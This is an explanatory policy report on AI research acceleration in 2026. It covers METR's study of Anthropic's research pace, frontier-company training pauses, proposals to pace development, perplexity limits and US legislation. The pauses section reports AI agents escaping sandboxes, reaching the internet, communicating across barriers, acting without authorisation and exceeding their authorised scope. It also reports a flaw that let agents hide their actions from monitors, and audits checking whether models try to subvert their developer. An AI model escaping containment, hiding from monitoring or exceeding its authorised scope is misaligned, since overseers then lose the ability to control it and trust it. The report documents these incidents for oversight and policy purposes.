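Measuring a trend would require every developer to report how often its agents leave their assigned task per thousand hours of work, and how serious each case was. Anthropic's count of six runs in 141,006 is a start, but the runs vary greatly in length and the count covers only the kind of incident the company was looking for. OpenAI's charts show how often certain behaviours occurred during a single training run, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's count.

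Interpretability researchers have no common measure of how much of a model they can explain. They can count the features they have found or the prompts they can account for, but they don't know how much remains unexplained. Capability researchers measure the length of the tasks that models can complete. OpenAI's 77% rise in safety work over eight months can't be compared directly with the roughly 4.7-fold growth in time horizons that a doubling every 3.6 months implies over the same period, because the first figure measures effort and the second measures results.

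Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press in December that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing" (WPXI). She may well be right, since the best models now do far more than those of 2023. But researchers also understand parts of commercial models that they didn't understand at all then, and nobody has compared the growth in capability with the growth in understanding on a common scale.

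Six staff from Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's new outside assessors, will spend four months checking whether training gave OpenAI's models a reason to subvert their developer, whether the models have tried to do so, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

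## AI that speeds up AI research (2026)

OpenAI and Anthropic already use their models to help build the next ones. If a better model speeds up research, its successor arrives sooner and speeds research up further. Narayanan excludes this process, called recursive self-improvement, from his forecast of slow change.

Lawmakers choose phase-in periods and review dates with some rate of AI progress in mind. If AI speeds up research after they vote, their rules will apply to more advanced models than they planned for. In November 2026 METR published a study of whether this was already happening at Anthropic.

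### What could slow the loop

Some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. The size of the speedup depends partly on how much of the work AI can accelerate. Suppose coding takes up half the time of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 55% as long, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would go only twice as fast.

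Researchers spend much of the remaining time on experiments. They test ideas by training models, and an AI that suggests ten times as many ideas doesn't give them ten times as many chips to test those ideas on. Small experiments need less computing power but, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, they can miss improvements that help mainly at large scale. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running, and METR's November tests suggest that models still lack the judgment to do this.

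Research also tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. If each new model makes research f times as fast, and the next improvement of the same size takes g times as much research, then each wait between models is g/f times as long as the last. If f is 1.5 and g is 1.2, a 12-month wait shrinks to 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1. With the two numbers swapped, it grows to 15 months, then almost 19. AI helps with the research in both cases, but progress accelerates by itself only when f is larger than g. In July METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models whether this feedback could sustain itself.

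Laboratories have so far dealt with the rising difficulty of research by buying more chips and hiring more people. This spending can improve models faster without any help from AI, so a study has to separate AI's contribution from the effects of growth in everything else.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly for data analysis.

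Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, improvements in algorithms, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

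| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, its own record overstates how much the frontier has accelerated. OpenAI's figures also suggest a smaller change across the industry. Its internal index has risen only 17% faster since August 2025 than Epoch AI's has since late 2024, though the two versions may not be strictly comparable.

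The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, using a different method. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and allowing for that jump flattens the recent trend. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports this objection and a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris points out that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. This defends METR's reasoning, but readers can't check the unpublished evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but found it convincing.

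METR itself also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. It added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

The acceleration is also hard to see from outside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace.

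### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from faster growth in its training compute. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

If Anthropic's research pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would be 1.2 without AI. AI would therefore make research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, the same share means AI makes research about 1.3 times as fast.

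Rodriguez considers it significant that the speed-up seems to start in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, AI's share must have grown since then.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It did not expect a shortage of computing power, data or ideas for better algorithms to stop progress in the following 12 months. METR is not confident in this assessment, because its view changed several times as it received more information.

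### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR could still publish those conclusions.

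Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called the details of the speed-up commercially sensitive and said that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. His reasons for not publishing the evidence don't apply to showing it confidentially to a government. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

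The redactions weaken some findings much more than others. Outsiders can debate the benchmark trend using the published scores, and even the sceptical readings mostly show some acceleration. They have to rely almost entirely on METR's judgment for the 80% attributed to AI and the lack of bottlenecks. That judgment deserves weight because METR is independent and was not paid. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to read it, so full publication might not settle the matter.

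### Other measures of research speed

Anthropic's system cards had already shown a speed-up. Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and Infobae gives 1.7 times from the later card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 times is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. The three figures are successive estimates from much the same data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

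Anthropic also estimated, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the measure counts tasks without showing how much each one contributed to a better model. McCandlish summarized METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

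Code output has grown more than anything else. Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents, The Decoder reported, though Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the increase still implies coding agents more than doubled what a researcher gets done. In one common economic model, total output is multiplied by the growth in code raised to the power of coding's share of the job. Eight times as much code would therefore double output if coding is a third of the job, and multiply it by 2.8 if coding is half.

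Kwa's argument assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Anthropic had found Claude's code somewhat worse than its employees' code in late 2025, so this assumption may not hold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

Surveys give the highest estimates of how much AI speeds up research, but they are the weakest evidence. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people had spent answering it. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered those answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them.

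A 12-fold gain for individuals could still mean a doubling for the company. If AI made just over half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go twice as fast. People who use AI also tend to overestimate how much it helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which workers overestimated their gains.

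### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, Anthropic described this as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress" (quoted in the blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information*) and said it had not reached the threshold.

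METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first risk report, from February, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought gave little information about the level of risk. It also overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it fully. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

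In the public version of its August report, Anthropic conceded that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

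METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that they appeared to have crossed it already.

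Part of the dispute is about the baseline. METR compared the present pace with that of 2024 and most of 2025, when Anthropic's researchers were already using AI to some extent, so the speed-up over a period without AI could be larger. But about a fifth of the increase had other causes, so METR's central figures fall slightly short of a doubling if only acceleration caused by AI counts.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny next to METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so no measurement now available could show whether Anthropic had passed the threshold. A company's response to that uncertainty is therefore what matters. When Anthropic faced similar doubt about biological weapons in May 2025, it activated stricter safeguards. In August 2026, it privately considered it plausible that it had passed the research threshold but publicly reported that it had not. The more cautious approach of 2025 would have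 suited the August evidence better.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in the latest filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold and is evaluating the implications. She says the company based this judgment on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic had planned to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers by then, and to monitor what happens inside its own AI development.

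Crossing the line doesn't by itself require Anthropic to stop, because the February version of its policy requires a delay only in two narrow situations that depend on its competitors. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company as treating self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as its core business plan in its first public share prospectus, and as claiming there that rivals will win if it fails.

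### Forecasts after the study

Several forecasters who follow this work closely moved their predicted dates earlier. Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, admitted that he had been seriously wrong. He said the study substantially raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within one to two years. Shlegeris gave about a one in three chance that companies build it within a year. Both forecasts depend on the speed-up continuing and growing, and on faster research producing large gains in ability beyond the tasks that METR can score.

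Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also noted that a doubling had come several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Reaching one early milestone gives limited support to the rest of the scenario, whose later events depend on further jumps that nobody has yet observed.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures gives similar dates, with half of the work automated in early 2027 and all of it in early 2028. Two points can't show whether the curve will flatten, but it probably will if Anthropic gave Claude the easiest work first. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March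 2028.

Larger panels have given much later dates for a different milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) in 2047. The panel answered before METR's study, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

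Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the dates refer to different events. A company could automate its AI research years before AI outperformed most lawyers, teachers and managers at every part of their jobs. People who expect automated AI research to speed up all other progress would put the two events close together, while those who expect experiments and unwritten knowledge to remain bottlenecks would put them decades apart. METR's finding is mostly relevant to the earlier event.

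### An 18-month delay at twice the pace

Illinois's SB 315 gives companies about 18 months before its most demanding duties begin. If models improve at twice the old rate throughout that period, they will advance as much as they previously would have in about 36 months.

| Pace compared with the old rate | Progress during 18 months, in months at the old rate |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 23 |
| 1.4 times | 25 |
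| 2 times | 36 |
| 3 times | 54 |
| 2 times for nine months, then 4 times | 54 |

The 36-month figure depends on Anthropic's pace being typical of the frontier, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is a reason to doubt that. It also depends on that pace holding for all 18 months, but a chip shortage could slow it and further automation could raise it. Finally, it depends on progress on easily checked tasks being a good measure of whatever the law is meant to control, which is a more reasonable assumption for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

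METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, about 3.6 months, already includes recent progress, so halving it to account for this doubling would count much of the same acceleration twice. At 3.6 months per doubling, time horizons double 5 times in 18 months, almost as many times as in 36 months at METR's original estimate of 7 months.

Faster AI progress would weaken some rules more than others. Illinois's requirement to follow a published framework would still make sense for a much stronger model, but the framework would become outdated sooner. If the pace doubled, the six months that can pass between Anthropic's risk reports would cover as much progress as a year did before. The models used inside the company can also be well ahead of those it sells, so a regulator who waits for a public release may start late.

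If the pace of AI progress had doubled, Illinois could have offset it by cutting the wait for companies from 18 months to nine. The state had passed its AI text in 56 days, so nearly all of the nine-month cut would have had to come from the time companies and auditors get to prepare.

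## Emergency measures and proposals to slow development (June to December 2026)

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls, not a law on AI, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Export controls let the government restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to restrict its next release too. Informal talks ended both restrictions within weeks.

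Export controls suit an emergency because Congress exempted them from the usual public consultation and most court review. The June order showed that the government could use an old power to stop a frontier model if it called the problem a matter of national security.

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation". Their complaint that it is less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rule-making fits the June episode. Other developers can't learn from private talks which capabilities will lead to a suspension or which safeguards will end one. An administration that lifts a restriction by informal agreement can reimpose it the same way, for reasons that may have little to do with safety. These faults would be serious in a permanent system but are more tolerable in a stopgap. Still, outsiders can't judge whether the suspension made anyone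 safer unless they know the terms of the deal.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he thought an executive order on AI from President Trump should go further and require tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

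### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, the companies began halting some of their own work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The table gives the three largest pauses in training.

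| Start | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What the company released next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August (OpenAI) | The Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning for models close to release; the largest planned training run | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September |
| 20 September (OpenAI) | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |
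| November (Anthropic) | No incident, according to Amodei | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks, until January | Still waiting in early December |

During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

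In an outside pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

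OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on 28 September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a successor to Astra.

Anthropic's delay was longer and had a different purpose. Amodei wanted stronger protection for the new model's weights and better alignment before pre-training began. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, began to move more than 100 others, and required tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admits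 will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. The Bulgarian news site Actualno notes that the company had released its latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

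These pauses were short given the pace of development they were meant to slow. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 7% in 11 days and about 30% in six weeks. Those figures overstate the progress forgone, because other research continued. Eleven days was enough to find and repair real escape routes, but it would have been far too short to explain why a model tries to escape.

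### The plan to pace the frontier

In July, employees of AI companies published a letter on "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing, but not halting, the most advanced development so that safety work and rules can catch up. In September, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter and adopted the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

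He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compared studying alignment on that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers now have something to study. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

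The comparison slightly undervalues the research done in 2023. Anthropic's own work on features began that year with a one-layer model and led to methods it later used on commercial models. But the point about agents holds, since nobody could have learned from GPT-4 how a thousand agents would behave on a shared message board.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
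2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step, accepting embedded evaluators. The idea comes from banking, where some supervisors work inside the banks they supervise. The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff. After the essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The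 Race They Started* observes that this does not endorse any particular policy.

Over the summer, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had instead proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers police themselves. An industry body can hire specialists and change its standards faster than a government agency. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea.

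The weakness of the model is that FINRA relies on government support that an industry body for AI would lack. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its work. AI has no comparable statute or agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart also cite the campaign group Better Markets, which finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with government support.

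### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for a federal law on companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News sets them out:

- Companies must assess a model's risks before they start training it and before they use it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or a tester that the government licenses, must test and audit the models. Officials can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
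- Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
- When a model is much more capable than earlier ones, its developer must wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. An agency can extend the wait.
- Models that reach set levels of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or officials can stop their training and deployment.

The waiting period is the newest of these ideas and targets full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which staff may use a new frontier model for safety and security research but not to make its successors more capable. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

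A 90-day wait would delay research by less than 90 days, because researchers would go on using the previous model. If the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 2 times as fast, researchers would do in 90 days what would take about 76 days with the new model, losing about two weeks. If the new model would make research 5 times as fast, they would lose about 59 days. The wait therefore slows research only a little when each model is slightly more useful than the last, and much more when a model brings a sudden jump, which is when people would most need time to examine it.

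Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they have obeyed the rules. A draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers was weaker. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the leaked draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, let companies pay their own evaluators, and made it so hard to block a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. A revised bill will show more clearly than the essay which restrictions the company will accept.

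### Perplexity as a measure of pace

Any agreement to limit progress needs a number that different companies can report. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in text it wasn't trained on.

For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the one that actually came next. Then, over n tokens,

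log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e raised to that number. If a model gave the right tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model did as well as someone choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

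OpenAI measured its models on its internal code. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures, assuming it uses natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
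| The level at which Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. One possible condition is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He also thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pre-training as early as 2027, and that alignment research is unlikely to keep up if developers make full use of them.

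One problem with compute thresholds is that they miss algorithmic improvements that produce a stronger base model with the same compute. Perplexity captures these improvements because it falls as the base model gets stronger. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers it a much better measure than compute for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right one. Developers should also be able to roughly predict whether a planned run would cross a perplexity limit, because OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's loss, which is the same quantity.

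Perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pre-training. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity. Gains from better tools and scaffolding don't show up either. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity can't show what an agent will do with access to real systems, and would rather test agents' actions in isolated environments.

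Comparing different companies' models is also difficult because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model's tokens average four characters and another's average three. Log-perplexities of 0.8 and 0.6 would both equal 0.2 per character, so the second model would look better even though both predicted the text equally well. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test data and the same method of dividing text. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring the error per byte of text in future.

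The lowest possible log-perplexity is also uncertain, because some text is unpredictable however good the model is, and nobody knows how much. On OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.6, but only about a sixth if it is 0.3. A fixed limit could therefore allow a small further advance or a very large one.

Nobody can tell from the scale at what level danger begins. Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which level, and that he doesn't know what will appear next. A limit at 0.70 would be a reasonable point to pause and assess, but an agreement that relied on it would also need tests of hacking, deception and control.

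OpenAI's leaders made perplexity part of a wider proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

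OpenAI's proposal depends on agreement among companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it names no initial limit, no one to verify compliance and no penalty. Amodei would instead have the law decide and let officials stop a company that disagreed.

### Washington, Beijing and the new Congress

Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown soon after Amodei's first essay. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord asks companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and leaves room for later regulation. WPXI reports that it is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

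The accord spread a practice that two companies had already promised to adopt. It gave no official the power to check whether the auditors were competent or to act on their findings. A company that ignored the accord would be in the same legal position as before.

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks on AI. Amodei welcomed both in a footnote to his second essay. The channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. China's state-run Global Times had dismissed Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

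The November elections changed the prospects for a law more than either agreement did. Democrats will hold at least 250 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats from January, according to Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours who wants much stricter rules. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need 4 Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required for a final vote. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and 40 House Republicans.

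Proposals in Congress include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports, and a "kill switch" that lets a company stop its systems. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Legislators haven't agreed whether a federal law should override state laws. Anthropic's essay and its leaked bill also differed on this question.

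Wiblin sees several ways round a veto. Congress could attach modest measures to bills a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill, or use hearings to question AI companies under oath. Senators could also refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI they oppose. But he thinks rules strong enough to slow the race would need another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face break-in, and he advises people to draft good laws now so that they are ready when it comes. Disasters have long put problems on the agenda, but a text prepared in advance could save months of drafting. In Illinois, legislators quickly passed a text that somebody else had already written.

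The public is more concerned about the pace of AI development than either party's leaders. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The poll doesn't show how many of them would accept higher prices or slower medical research in exchange for slower AI development.

### Would pacing work?

Most opponents first raise competition with China. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wrote in his second essay that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a pause of a year or two by the Americans alone could erase the lead. This is one of his reasons against stopping altogether. At today's rates, a 90-day waiting period would probably shorten the lead by only weeks, because the old model keeps working, but delaying a new model's pre-training by six weeks would set that new model back by nearly the full six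 weeks.

He replies that the United States can protect its lead in other ways, above all by keeping advanced chips out of China, but also by improving security. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models. If it is, racing ahead mostly gives China better models, and a delay spent protecting the weights could preserve more of the lead than it gives up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and presses him to state whether he would want a full pause if every country joined. Amodei opposes stopping partly because of China and partly because he believes he can build AI safely, and only his answer would show how much each reason matters.

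Domestic competition is a more immediate problem. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while OpenAI and Anthropic were describing their restraint. *ChatGPT Turns 4*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that OpenAI complains it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position. This is a good argument for a common rule and gives little reason to expect voluntary pacing to last.

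Amodei put embedded evaluators first because a common rule needs somebody to check it. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz reports that neither laboratory has given evaluators quite the employee-like access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's redactions from METR's study of the company's research pace show the same conflict between access and secrecy.

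The waiting period would be especially hard for outsiders to monitor. A model that helps researchers make training more stable or write better tests may improve both safety and capability, so an evaluator would have to judge what a project was for. Large training runs are easier to check because they use many chips for weeks. Evaluators inside the company could probably catch an open breach of either rule, but the company would face consequences only if the breach were made public or had to be reported to a regulator.

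Critics also suspect that the leading companies want to lock in their lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic was ahead, and preparing to sell shares, when it asked for a slowdown. Mowshowitz reports that the company's share prospectus says the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules which only firms with large legal teams can satisfy would let the leading companies shut out new competitors. He also asks who will control the officials with the power to stop a model.

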